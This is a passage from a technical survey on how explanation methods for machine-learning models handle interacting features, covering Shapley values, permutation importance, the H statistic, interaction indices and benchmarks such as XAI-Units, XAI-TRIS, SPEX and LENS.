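Precision gives only a range for the share of texts in which a method ranks both tokens in the top two. If that share is b, and a share c of the texts has exactly one of the tokens in the top two, then precision p is b + c/2. When p is at least 0.5, b therefore lies between 2p − 1 and p. For BERT on long film reviews with the token-in-context rule, the gradient norm's precision was 0.87, so it found both tokens in 74 to 87 per cent of the reviews. For the LSTM on Wikipedia comments with the ordered pair, its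 precision was 0.56, so the share could be anywhere from 12 to 56 per cent.

In those comments, averaging the gradient's components had a similar precision, 0.60, but a mean rank of 21. Bastings and colleagues conclude that the method consistently ranks one token at the top and the other far down. That may be true, but the averages would be the same if the method put both tokens in the top two in 60 per cent of the comments and neither there in the rest, where a reader would have to go down about 50 places on average to find both. Reporting the share of texts with both tokens in the top two would settle the question without new experiments.

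### Four features in two pairs

When a rule contains more than one interaction, a correct ranking also doesn't show which features interact with each other. Suppose a hospital's model raises an alarm if a patient takes two drugs that are dangerous in combination. A patient takes drugs A, B, C and D, which form two dangerous pairs, and the explanation of the alarm ranks these four above everything else. The explanation's precision at 4 is 1, but the ranking doesn't show whether the pairs are AB and CD, AC and BD, or AD and BC.

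The doctor wants to end the alarm by stopping two drugs. If the pairs are AB and CD, stopping A and C works, but stopping A and B leaves the patient on C and D, so the alarm continues. For each possible pairing, four of the six ways to stop two drugs work, but the list does not show which four. There are 15 possible pairings for three pairs of drugs and 105 for four.

Adding the attribution numbers to the ranking would not help. The four drugs play the same role, so a method that treats equivalent features alike gives them equal numbers. If the numbers add up to the alarm's value of 1, each drug gets 0.25 under all three pairings.

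### One number per feature, one output per subset

Sarpong and Commey describe attribution methods with a value function v, where v(S) is the model's output when only the features in the subset S are present. With n features there are 2^n subsets, but an attribution has only n numbers, which is the general reason a perfect ranking can miss an interaction.

If the effects of n features add up, n attributions are enough to describe how the output changes across subsets. The output for any subset is the output with no features present plus the attributions of the features in the subset. If the effects don't add up, describing the outputs for all subsets can take up to 2^n − n − 1 further numbers. That is one number for two features (their interaction) and 1,013 for ten. A reader who already knows the form of the rule needs less information. For example, if they know that the rule is an AND,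 the names of its features describe it completely.

*Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (2025) points out that when two features interact, measuring the influence of x1 requires either fixing x2 or averaging over its values. Under OR, for example, switching x1 on changes the output by 1 if x2 is off and by 0 if x2 is on. An attribution of 0.5 for x1 is the average of these two effects.

Shapley values average a feature's effect over all orders of adding the features. For the input x1 = x2 = 1, with absent features set to 0, the first feature added under AND contributes 0 and the second contributes 1. Under OR, the first contributes 1 and the second contributes 0. Each feature comes first in one of the two orders, so both get 0.5 under either rule. The rules differ here only in whether the first or second feature added changes the output, and averaging removes that difference.

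| Rule | Output with neither, one and both features present | Shapley value of each, absent features set to 0 | Shapley value of each, absent features drawn at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0, 0.5, 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| AND | 0, 0, 1 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| OR | 0, 1, 1 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| MATCH | 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 0.25 |

The second column shows the outputs when absent features are set to 0. With this replacement, three of the rules have identical attributions, and MATCH appears not to use its features. Random replacement separates AND from OR, but it gives the same attribution to the average, which has no interaction, and to MATCH, which consists only of interaction. Using both replacements would distinguish all four rules, but only for someone who knew that these were the candidates.

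Equal attributions can also hide differences in how much the output changes when each feature is removed. *Shapley Sets* (2023) gives the example f = x1 + 2·x2·x3, where the features are independent and average 0. For the input (1, 1, 1), the output is 3 and each feature gets a Shapley value of 1. But setting x1 to 0 lowers the output by 1, while setting x2, x3 or both to 0 lowers it by 2, because any of these changes removes the whole product. The paper proposes treating x2 and x3 as a group with a joint attribution of 2.

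*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes a model that multiplies d independent features, each with an average of 0. Every feature gets the same Shapley value, f(x)/d, whatever its own value, because the expected output stays at 0 until the last feature is known. For the input (10, 0.1, 2), the output is 2 and each feature gets 2/3. The paper concludes that Shapley values are not very informative for models whose feature effects are not additive.

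*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) studies networks that explain themselves by computing their output as a sum of one contribution per feature. It defines the error as the difference between the true effect of inserting a set of features and the sum of their contributions. For polynomials with correlated features, it proves a lower bound on the total error of any such network, and this bound grows exponentially with the number of features. Some of this growth is expected because the number of possible sets doubles with each feature, but the error for a single set can also be large. For an AND of ten features that are all 1, equal attributions of 0.1 imply that removing one feature lowers the output by 0.1, but the output actually falls from 1 to 0.

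### What a correct list is still good for

Rank-based scores are still useful because planted pairs test whether a method can find features that matter only in combination. A method that only counted how often each word occurs with each label would find nothing in the ordered-pair texts, because each token is equally common under both labels. The two-token rules also exposed the weakness of gradient times input on the LSTM, which the single-token rules had not.

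A developer may also need to know only which tokens the rule uses. A review of 200 tokens contains 19,900 pairs, and a perfect ranking reduces them to one. The developer can then run the model on five versions of a text: one with neither token, two with one token each, and two with both tokens, one in each order. The five outputs show how the rule works. Larger rules are harder to test this way, because ten features have 1,024 combinations even if their order does not matter.

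Bastings and colleagues also did not claim that highlighted words explain a model completely. They chose rules about individual words because attributions score individual words, and they doubted that a person could recognise even a simple grammatical rule from a dozen highlights. They listed as a limitation that such scores do not reveal the model's logic or the interactions between its inputs.

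Half credit and averaging are faults of the score. The rankings show whether both tokens came first, so a better score, such as the share of texts with both tokens found, fixes both faults. The four rules and the drug pairs show a limit of the explanation. Their correct rankings are identical, so no way of scoring the rankings can distinguish them, and only an explanation that contains more information would help.

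However, the two limits reinforce each other. Bastings and colleagues suggest testing newer methods designed to account for interactions. *Faith-Shap* (2022), for example, argues that scores for single features are not always enough when interactions are strong, and also scores combinations. If a method reports pairs, a tester has to turn them into a list of single tokens before computing precision at k, which discards the information that makes the method different. On the drug alarm, a correct list of pairs and a correct list of single drugs would both have a precision of 1.

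### Precision on data with interactions

The explanations so far have found the right features, but in practice interactions also seem to make those features harder to find. In *AGOP-IxG*, Katakam (2026) measured precision at k on three artificial tasks with 20 features and three classes. The model, a small neural network, predicts the class with the highest score. In the linear task, the class scores are weighted sums of five features. The nonlinear task uses sines, squares and one product of two features. In the interaction task, the scores are x1x2 + x3, x4x5 + x6 and x1x4 + x2x5. AGOP-IxG is Katakam's method, a version of gradient times input that favours directions in which the model's output varies consistently across the training data.

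| Method | Linear | Nonlinear | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.90 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| LIME | 0.92 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| SHAP | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Gradient times input | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| Random ranking | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 |

LIME falls from first place to last, and on the interaction task it is only slightly better than a random ranking. This is not surprising, because it fits a linear model around each input. But interaction may not be the main reason the other methods do worse, since precision falls about as far on the nonlinear task, where most terms involve only one feature.

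The reference ranking may also be part of the problem. For these two tasks, Katakam multiplied each feature by the gradient of the true score. If the true score is the score of one class, as it is in the linear task, the gradient is zero for every feature that class does not use. Each class in the interaction task uses three or four features, but the reference list has six places. Features with a reference value of 0 would then fill the remaining places, and a method would lose points for choosing different ones. This cannot happen in the linear task because every class uses all five features.

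### Errors in the numbers

In *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, Carmichael and Scheirer (2023) compared the attributions themselves with known contributions. They generated 2,000 formulas, each a sum of terms, and varied the number of features, the number of interactions and the number of features in each interaction. A typical formula is x1 + e^x4 + log(x1x4) + x4/x1. The value of each term is its true contribution to the output.

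An interaction term has one contribution, but an attribution gives a separate number to each feature in the term. Carmichael and Scheirer therefore add up the attributions of the features that share a term. For the model 3x1 + 2x2x3 and the input (1, 1, 1), the true contributions are 3 and 2. The attributions (3, 1, 1) and (3, 2, 0) both get a perfect score because the test doesn't measure how a method divides credit within an interaction. If the terms overlap, as in the longer formula, the test can compare little except the total. They acknowledge that the test would be uninformative for most deep networks, and report a separate measure of how closely the features of the model's terms match those of the explanation.

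They tested SHAP, LIME, partial dependence, MAPLE and SHAPR. Partial dependence averages the output over the other features, MAPLE fits local linear models using a tree ensemble, and SHAPR is a version of SHAP for correlated features. For all five methods, the error grew with the number of features, the number of interactions and the number of features in each interaction. SHAP had the smallest errors. They present these results as plots and don't give a number for the effect of interactions alone.

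The methods also did not all explain the same formulas. *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2021), an earlier version of the study, reports that SHAP produced explanations for 91 per cent of the formulas, partial dependence for 82, MAPLE for 80, SHAPR for 40 and LIME for 39. Some methods altered the inputs in ways that made a formula undefined, and others ran out of time or memory. LIME seemed to improve as the number of features grew, because it managed to explain only the simpler formulas among the large ones.

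SHAP leads partly because of the test's design. When a model is a sum of parts that share no features, the exact Shapley values of the features in each part add up to that part's contribution minus its average. Carmichael and Scheirer compare these totals after adding the average back. The exact Shapley values that SHAP estimates would therefore have no error in this test, however strong the interactions. SHAP's errors must come from estimating those values from a limited number of samples.

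The results on real data fit this explanation. Carmichael and Scheirer trained models with a known additive structure on house prices, reoffending, home loans and handwritten digits. They measured error as cosine distance, which is 0 when the attributions are proportional to the true contributions and 1 when they are unrelated. SHAP's error was at most 0.003 on the three tabular datasets and 0.049 on the digits. LIME's error ranged from 0.06 to 0.95.

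*XAI-Units*, the benchmark that includes the trigger-word test, also checks attributions on small networks with known rules. In its interaction test, a feature has one weight when a switch is 0 and another when the switch is 1. For example, the effect of salary on a credit score might depend on the applicant's age group. *XAI-Units* reports the mean squared difference between each method's attributions and a reference attribution. All columns in the table except one are for networks with weights set by hand. DeepLIFT compares the activity of each unit in the network with its activity on a reference input. KernelSHAP and Shapley sampling both estimate Shapley values.

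| Method | Weighted sum | Interaction | Interaction, trained network | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0 | 0 | 0.089 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 0 | 0 | 0.084 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient times input | 0 | 0 | 0.124 | 0.094 | 3.287 |
| Shapley sampling | 0 | 0.073 | 0.074 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| KernelSHAP | 0 | 0.128 | 0.131 | 0.355 | 0.352 |
| LIME | 0 | 0.099 | 0.104 | 0.064 | 0.064 |

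Every method is exact on the weighted sum, but most make errors on the other rules. On AND and OR, KernelSHAP's error is about 35 times that of Shapley sampling, although both estimate the same kind of quantity. As with the 2,000 formulas, much of the error seems to come from estimation, which is harder when features interact. The trained network follows the interaction rule only approximately, and even the methods that were exact on the hand-set network make errors on it.

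The errors in the interaction test also depend on how the reference divides the credit. Suppose a feature has the value 2, its weight is 1 with the switch off and 3 with the switch on, and the switch is on. The output is 6. The reference sets the feature to 0 first, which removes all 6 points, and then turns off the switch, which changes nothing, so the feature gets 6 and the switch gets 0. The exact Shapley values are 4 and 2. The benchmark counts their difference from the reference as an error, although turning off the switch alone would lower the output from 6 to 2. Precision at 2 would instead reward giving the switch credit. An explanation that matched the reference exactly would give it none and could lose half of its score for missing a planted feature.

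For AND and OR, the reference divides the credit equally among the features that would have to change. When all ten features are true, each gets the same credit under both rules. Even an explanation with an error of 0 on that input wouldn't show whether one false feature is enough to change the output or all ten have to be false.

### MATCH in pictures

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, built a version of MATCH out of images. Each 64-by-64-pixel picture contains a T and an L, both made of four blocks, on a noisy background. Each shape is either brighter or darker than its surroundings. The picture belongs to one class if both shapes are brighter or both are darker, and to the other if they differ. All four combinations are equally common, so neither shape alone carries any information about the class. Clark and colleagues generated 40,000 pictures for each type of background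 and trained two kinds of neural network, which classified 99.9 to 100 per cent of the test pictures correctly.

In the linear task used for comparison, a picture contains either the T at the top left or the L at the bottom right. One corner is enough to identify the class, because a missing shape is as informative as a present one. Yet the correct explanation in both tasks is the same set of pixels, those where the two shapes can appear. A heat map that covers exactly these pixels gets a perfect score in both, and someone who saw only the map could not tell which task the network had learned.

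Clark and colleagues computed precision, with k equal to the number of pixels in the shapes, and two other scores. One of these, the share of the total attribution that falls inside the shapes, was meant to avoid penalising an explanation for leaving out pixels that the network does not need. This is reasonable for individual pixels, but the score also does not penalise an explanation for leaving out a whole shape that the network does need. In the MATCH task, the T gives no information about the class without the L, so a network with perfect accuracy has to use both, but a map that highlights only the T would still get a perfect score of 1.

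They tested 16 explanation methods and four simple baselines that ignore the network. In the MATCH task, an edge detector did better than nearly all the explanation methods on smooth backgrounds, where neighbouring pixels are correlated. PatternNet and PatternAttribution, which estimate the typical signal that each unit of a network responds to, did best. Clark and colleagues expected this, because both shapes appear in the same places in every picture.

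The poor results of the other methods do not show how much harm the interaction did. Correlated backgrounds also lowered the scores in most of the other tasks, including the linear one. Clark and colleagues attribute this to background pixels that a network can use to subtract noise from the shapes, much as the model in the blood pressure example uses age. The MATCH and linear tasks also differ in how visible the shapes are, because Clark and colleagues adjusted the visibility until the networks reached at least 80 per cent accuracy. The shapes had more than three times as much weight in the MATCH pictures as in the linear ones on white noise, and five times as much on smooth backgrounds.

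## Tests that register features acting together

Many rules share the same perfect ranking of single features, so a test for interaction has to change features together and compare the effect with that of changing each one alone. A small extension of permutation importance does this for a whole dataset. Other methods score pairs or larger groups of features in a single prediction, and those scores have to be tested separately.

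### Shuffling two features as a block

Au, Herbinger and colleagues (2021), in *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot*, define the permutation importance of a group of features as the rise in error when all columns in the group get the same shuffle. Each row then receives the group's values from a single other row. This preserves the relations within the group and breaks only its connection to y and to the other features. With squared loss and a model that computes the rule exactly, the four rules give these scores:

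| Rule | x1 alone | x2 alone | Sum | Both as a block | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| AND | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/8 | 1/8 |
| OR | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/8 | 1/8 |
| MATCH | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The gap is the sum of the single scores minus the block score. Its meaning follows from the definition of the total index for a set of features. According to *A new paradigm for global sensitivity analysis* (2024), this index adds up the Sobol indices of all groups of features that overlap with the set. Suppose the features are independent. Let A be the variance from terms that contain x1 but not x2, B the variance from terms that contain x2 but not x1, and C the variance from terms that contain both. Each permutation score is twice a total index:

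- Shuffling x1 gives 2(A + C).
- Shuffling x2 gives 2(B + C).
- Shuffling both gives 2(A + B + C).

C is the variance of all interactions that contain both features. The single scores include it twice and the block score includes it once, so the gap is 2C. Like the single scores, the gap can't distinguish AND from OR, because variance doesn't show an interaction's sign.

It can solve the puzzle of the four drugs, though. Suppose patients take each of the drugs A, B, C and D independently half of the time, and the alarm goes off for A with B or for C with D. Each drug scores 3/16 on its own. The gap is 3/32 for the two dangerous pairs and 1/32 for the other four. (Those four are not zero because one dangerous pair makes the other redundant.)

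The gap is hard to interpret when features are correlated. In the duplicate example, the gap is −1/4 for the average, which has no interaction, and 0 for AND, which has one. Au and colleagues suggest putting correlated features in the same group, which avoids separating them but also prevents comparing them.

Au and colleagues also measure what a group contributes without the other groups. When every column is shuffled, restoring x1 lowers the error from 3/8 to 1/4 under AND, so x1 scores 1/8. Under MATCH, the error stays at 1/2, so x1 scores 0. Comparing this score with the ordinary one works like comparing the closed and total indices described earlier. The comparison needs two scores per feature instead of one per pair, but it doesn't identify which features act together.

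Rewolinski and colleagues make this comparison for the choices in a data analysis. One of their examples is a disputed study of whether hurricanes with female names are deadlier, where seven choices combine to give 1,728 possible analyses. The choice of whether to take the logarithm of the storm damage had the third-largest total index, 1.035, but its index on its own was only 0.001. This choice ranked last in a regression without interaction terms.

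A test can detect an interaction only if the model has learned it. In a constructed example with three yes-or-no choices, Rewolinski and colleagues let the first two affect a result only through their interaction. Switching either one changed the result by 5 percentage points, and switching the third changed it by 4. But the permutation scores of a random forest ranked the third choice highest, because many trees were trained on data missing some of the eight combinations and predicted something close to the average for those. The ranking may describe the forest accurately, but it doesn't match the actual effects of the choices.

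### The H statistic

Friedman and Popescu introduced a widely used measure of interaction in 2008. To compute it for two features, one sets them to the values a and b in every row, leaves the other features as they are, and averages the model's outputs. This average is F(a, b). The next step removes what each feature does by itself:

r(a, b) = F(a, b) − (average of F over b) − (average of F over a) + (overall average of F)

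H² = (average of r²) / (variance of F)

H² is the share of the pair's combined effect that comes from interaction. It is 0 for the average, 1/3 for AND and OR, and 1 for MATCH.

Averaging over the other features can hide an interaction. Suppose a model returns 1 when an odd number of three features are 1, a rule called parity. When any two features are fixed, both outputs are still equally likely because the third can vary, so F is always 1/2 and shows no interaction in any pair. The gap from block shuffling is 1/2 for every pair, because it includes interactions with features outside the pair.

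Dividing by the variance can also give a tiny false interaction a higher score than a real one. Gao and Sun (2026) illustrate this in *Beyond Interaction Scores* with four independent features that are each −1 or 1. The true function is 10x1 + x1x2, and the model has also learned a tiny false term, εx3x4. For x1 and x2, the average of r² is 1 and the variance of F is 101, so H² is 1/101. For x3 and x4, H² is 1 however small ε is, because the pair has no other effect.

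Gao and Sun rank feature pairs by the average of r² without the division used in H², as others had done before them. They tested this on twelve functions with known interactions, using XGBoost models trained on 10,000 cases. They measured Recall@15, the share of truly interacting pairs that ranked in the top 15. It was 0.48 for H², 0.88 for the undivided score and 0.87 for a method designed for tree models. Of the non-interacting pairs in the top 15 of H², 88 per cent joined two irrelevant features.

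Recall@15 is also a ranking score, but for pairs of features instead of single features. A perfect score would not show whether each pair follows AND, OR or MATCH, but the table of r values used to rank the pairs does. Under AND, r is +0.25 when the features are equal and −0.25 when they differ, and under OR the signs are reversed.

### Does an interaction replicate?

A ranking also doesn't show how many pairs to keep, and a high score may come from noise in the training data. Gao and Sun therefore propose LENS, which trains two models on separate parts of the data and checks how much of the first model's r table the second reproduces. LENS keeps a pair only if the reproduced part is clearly larger than a quarter of the pair's own strength, a quarter of the typical strength of all pairs, and 2 per cent of the spread of the predictions. The last condition excludes patterns that both models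 share but that are too faint to matter.

In simulated data with 50 features and three interacting pairs, LENS returned exactly those three of the 1,225 possible pairs in 19 of 20 runs. A significance test based on H² returned 74 pairs on average, and more than 95 per cent of them were false. But when Gao and Sun added noisy copies of two interacting features, LENS with XGBoost returned the true pair and two pairs that involved copies in 19 of 20 runs.

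Another test of LENS used 678,013 French car insurance policies. The strongest pair was the car's age and brand. New cars of one brand had 0.45 claims per year, compared with 0.08 for older cars of that brand and 0.10 to 0.19 for new cars of other brands. In the first of five splits of the data, the second model reproduced 78 per cent of this pattern. The fifth-strongest pair was the car's age and region, but the second model reproduced only 3 per cent of its pattern, so LENS rejected it.

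That rejection is useful to an insurer deciding which interactions to build into its prices. But rejecting the interaction would be a mistake when explaining the first model, because that model's predictions do depend on age and region together. Replication tests whether the learning method finds an interaction reliably, not whether an explanation is faithful to one particular model, so the paper's undivided ranking score is more relevant to faithfulness.

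### Signed scores for one prediction

Block shuffling and H² describe a whole dataset and have no sign. For a single input, one can compare four outputs directly:

interaction of i and j = v(all features) − v(all but i) − v(all but j) + v(all but i and j)

Here v is the model's output when only the listed features are present. At x1 = x2 = 1, with absent features set to 0, this equals the interaction I from the first section, which differs for each of the four rules.

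In a larger model, the result can depend on which other features are present. The Shapley interaction index, which Grabisch and Roubens described in 1999, averages over these possibilities:

index of i and j = sum over S of |S|!(n − |S| − 2)!/(n − 1)! × [v(S, i, j) − v(S, i) − v(S, j) + v(S)]

S runs over every set of features that contains neither i nor j, |S| is the number of features in S, and n is the total number of features. With ten features in total, there are 256 possible sets S. Variants such as the Shapley–Taylor index and Faith-Shap divide the prediction among single features and combinations up to a chosen size.

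Averaging loses information here too. Parity and a rule that returns 1 if all three features are equal both return 1 at the input (1, 1, 1). If absent features are drawn at random, every pair gets an index of 1/4 under both rules. But switching two features to 0 leaves parity's output at 1 and changes the other rule's output to 0. Parity consists of a single three-way interaction, which the index spreads over the pairs, while the other rule consists of three pairwise interactions.

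In *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) prove that signed pair scores fail on parity in one of two ways. The Shapley–Taylor index and Faith-Shap give every pair 0, so a report on pairs misses the interaction. The Shapley interaction index gives every pair 1/4 or −1/4, which looks like an ordinary pair effect. They conclude that one number per pair cannot separate three kinds of contribution: unique (what only this feature provides), redundant (what others also provide) and synergistic (what appears only in combination). They acknowledge that the proof covers parity and not every model. A report that also scored groups of three would show the parity interaction, so the failure depends partly on scoring only pairs.

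### Describing how a feature acts

Aghilar and colleagues replace the single number with three. Let L(C) be the expected loss when the features in C keep their values and the others are drawn at random. The gain from feature i in the context C is L(C) minus the loss after i joins C. Then:

- unique = the smallest gain in any context
- redundant = the gain without any other features − the smallest gain
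- synergistic = the largest gain − the gain without any other features

Oh instead labels each feature by comparing two effects. The standalone effect is the change in output when the feature's value is put into a row drawn from the data. The in-context effect is the change in output when a random value replaces that value in the input being explained. A feature is "standalone" if the two effects are about equal, "amplified" if the context strengthens its effect, and "reversed" if the context changes the effect's direction. If the context weakens the effect, the feature is "redundant" when the other features supply at least half of what was lost, and "gated" when they don't. Features with no relevant effect are "inactive".

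Applied to x1, with squared loss and random replacement, the two proposals give these results:

| Rule and input (x1, x2) | Pair score | Unique | Redundant | Synergistic | Oh's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average at (1, 1) | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | standalone |
| AND at (1, 1) | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 | amplified |
| OR at (1, 1) | −1/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | redundant |
| MATCH at (1, 1) | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | amplified |
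| AND at (1, 0) | −1/4 | −1/4 | 0 | 1/4 | gated |

Both proposals distinguish OR at (1, 1) from AND at (1, 0), which have the same pair score for opposite reasons. Under OR, x1 is unnecessary because x2 already turns the output on, whereas under AND, x1 cannot turn the output on because x2 keeps it off.

Each proposal also has a weakness. The average contains no interaction, yet half of x1's contribution counts as redundant because revealing the first feature lowers the squared loss from 3/8 to 1/8, while revealing the second lowers it only from 1/8 to 0, although both raise the expected output by 0.25. Oh's labels are the same for AND and MATCH, even though the two functions respond differently when both features are switched off. Neither proposal identifies a feature's partner unless one also computes scores for pairs.

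In Oh's experiments on trained models, precision at k for interacting pairs was 0.86 to 0.91, compared with 0.91 to 0.95 for methods designed to find pairs. Interaction values alone never distinguished a redundant feature from a gated one, but the labels identified these cases about 75 per cent of the time. Labels computed from Shapley interaction values did about as well, so the benefit comes from the labels, not from Oh's way of estimating the effects. In a model of medical insurance costs, smoking had a large effect of its own, and its interaction with the other features changed sign at a body-mass index of 30.

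One feature can also be redundant given another without the reverse being true. Masoomi, Hill and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations of Black-Box Models Based on Directional Feature Interactions*, measure the importance of one feature when another is already present. They explain a negative rating for the review "The movie is the worst; surprisingly awful". Once "worst" is present, "surprisingly" has no influence, but "worst" keeps its influence when "surprisingly" is present. "Awful" and "worst" are interchangeable because each cancels the other's influence. A symmetric pair score can't show the direction of redundancy.

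Shamail and McWhite (2025), in *A General Algorithm for Detecting Higher-Order Interactions via Random Sequential Additions*, instead put synergy and redundancy on one scale, from −1 for pure synergy to +1 for pure redundancy. They add features in random order and record how much each one lowers the error. For the product of three features, every pair scored about −0.7. A reader could suspect a three-way interaction from these scores, but three separate pairwise interactions might produce similar scores.

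### Scoring explanations made of interactions

Recall@15 and precision at k check whether an explanation finds the right pairs. To check the numbers as well, one can treat the explanation as a formula f̂ that predicts the model's output for any subset of features, and compare it with the actual output f on random subsets:

R² = 1 − (sum of (f̂ − f)²) / (sum of (f − average of f)²)

A perfect formula scores 1, and always predicting the model's average output scores 0. When absent features are set to 0, the best formula with one number per feature and a constant scores 1 for the model that averages its features, 2/3 for AND and OR, and 0 for MATCH. Adding one number for the pair brings every score to 1. The test also distinguishes AND from OR, because using the AND formula to explain an OR model scores −5/3.

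*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) used this test on language-model explanations with up to about 1,000 features. Earlier interaction methods check every combination up to a chosen size and become impractical beyond about 20 features. SPEX assumes that only a few combinations matter. It hides words in patterns taken from error-correcting codes, which are used to locate the damaged parts of a received message. The same kind of decoding identifies the important combinations from the model's outputs without trying each one.

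Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews and on two sets of questions that require combining facts from a text. On long inputs, where other interaction methods could not run, its R² was up to 20 per cent higher than for methods that give each feature a single score. In the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", the single-score methods gave "never" and "fails" separate positive scores, while SPEX identified the double negative as an interaction between the two words.

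If all random subsets of a 1,000-word text are equally likely, almost all of them hide between 450 and 550 words. A high R² then shows only that the explanation predicts the model's behaviour when about half the words are hidden. The explanation may be less accurate when only one or two words are missing.

Joint removal stays closer to the original input. Kang and colleagues use each explanation to find the r features whose joint removal it predicts will change the output most, then remove them and measure the actual change. This avoids the problem that removing features in ranked order has with MATCH. With r = 2, a correct formula would select x1 and an irrelevant feature, because it predicts that removing both x1 and x2 restores the output. On inputs of 32 to 63 features, SPEX did about as well as pair methods on film reviews and better than all other methods on the two question sets.

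The third test scored each of the top ten combinations by the share of its sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary for answering a question. SPEX did best, but a single marked sentence on its own also gets full credit, so an explanation can score well without finding the combination. The test also measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024), in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, asked whether explanations made of pairs do better than lists of single words. They tested the three types of explanation described in the first section on two tasks, with two language models (BERT and BART) and three ways of computing scores, which makes twelve cases. Each explanation could name the same number of different tokens. The table shows how often each type came first:

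| Test | Single tokens | Token pairs | Phrase pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 7 of 12 | 5 of 12 | none |
| Sufficiency | 3 of 12 | 2 of 12 | 7 of 12 |

When a second model used the explanations to predict the first model's outputs, phrase pairs also came first in 9 of 12 cases, improving the second model's F1 score by up to 7.9 points. Sun and colleagues think phrase pairs did well because phrases provide context, and scored low on comprehensiveness because they include extra words that don't affect the prediction.

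Like precision at k, the removal tests flatten pairs into a list of tokens, so the results show which type of explanation selects better tokens but not whether the pairs correspond to interactions in the model.

### Cost and readability

The number of possible interactions grows quickly with the number of features. A text of 1,000 words has 499,500 pairs, about 166 million groups of three, and more subsets than any computer could check. SPEX avoids checking most of them but still needs roughly 38,000 runs of the model to explain one text of that length with the settings Kang and colleagues used. LENS trains only two models but makes about 1.7 billion predictions to test 1,225 pairs, which takes four minutes on one graphics processor. Gao and Sun estimate that a test based on retraining would have to train about 63,000 models and would take five days.

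Shortcuts depend on assumptions about the model. SPEX can fail if many combinations matter, and how many matter depends on how one writes the rule. SPEX describes outputs as a sum of parity terms. In that form, MATCH needs only a constant and one other term, while an AND of ten features needs 1,024 terms, though it would be a single term if written as a product.

In *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) study how hard it is to find the smallest set of features that provably fixes a prediction, however the other features vary within a given range. For networks that add up a separate effect for each feature, the number of checks grows only in proportion to the number of features. If the network includes interactions, even among groups of some fixed size, the worst case requires exponentially many checks under standard assumptions. Refaeli and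 colleagues found faster methods for networks whose interactions overlap little.

People also have to interpret the interactions that these tests find. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a changed version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people, and it answered wrongly 92.1 per cent of the time. SPEX traced the error partly to a combination of four words: both occurrences of "trolley", plus "pulling" and "lever". The four words don't explain the error by themselves, but Kang and colleagues suggest that the model was following the familiar version of the puzzle. They note that reading interactions by hand can be slow. Sun and colleagues found that importance was spread more evenly over token pairs than over single tokens or phrase pairs, so a short list of token pairs leaves out more of it.

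### Units inside a model

The same question arises for features inside a network. A crosscoder is a second network that learns to describe the activity of several layers as a sum of a small number of features. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something recognisable, such as a topic. But the original network's neurons combine features rather than processing each one separately, so a list of the active features does not explain the computation.

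*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) measures how much features combine. Its method finds the feature that contributes most to each neuron and counts the contributions of all others as interaction with that feature. A contribution is the feature's activity times the strength of its connection to the neuron, weighted by how strongly the neuron affects the layer's output. In a small model that writes children's stories, keeping only the largest contribution at each neuron preserved 10 per cent of the performance of the full crosscoder description. This rose to 63 per cent for a crosscoder trained with a penalty on interactions. With a stronger penalty, the full description lost about half of its accuracy in the layer studied.

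Removing features according to this measure gave results similar to those with the Shapley–Taylor index, which takes exponentially longer to compute. However, the measure differs from interaction as defined by the formula for I. Suppose a neuron adds two contributions and replaces negative totals with 0. Contributions of 3 and 2 produce 5, the sum of their separate effects, so I is 0. Contributions of 3 and −2 produce 1, while alone they produce 3 and 0, so I is −2. The crosscoder measure, before weighting, is 2 in both cases. The measure is best understood as a limit on the error from ignoring the smaller features, and adding their separate effects would remove some of that error.
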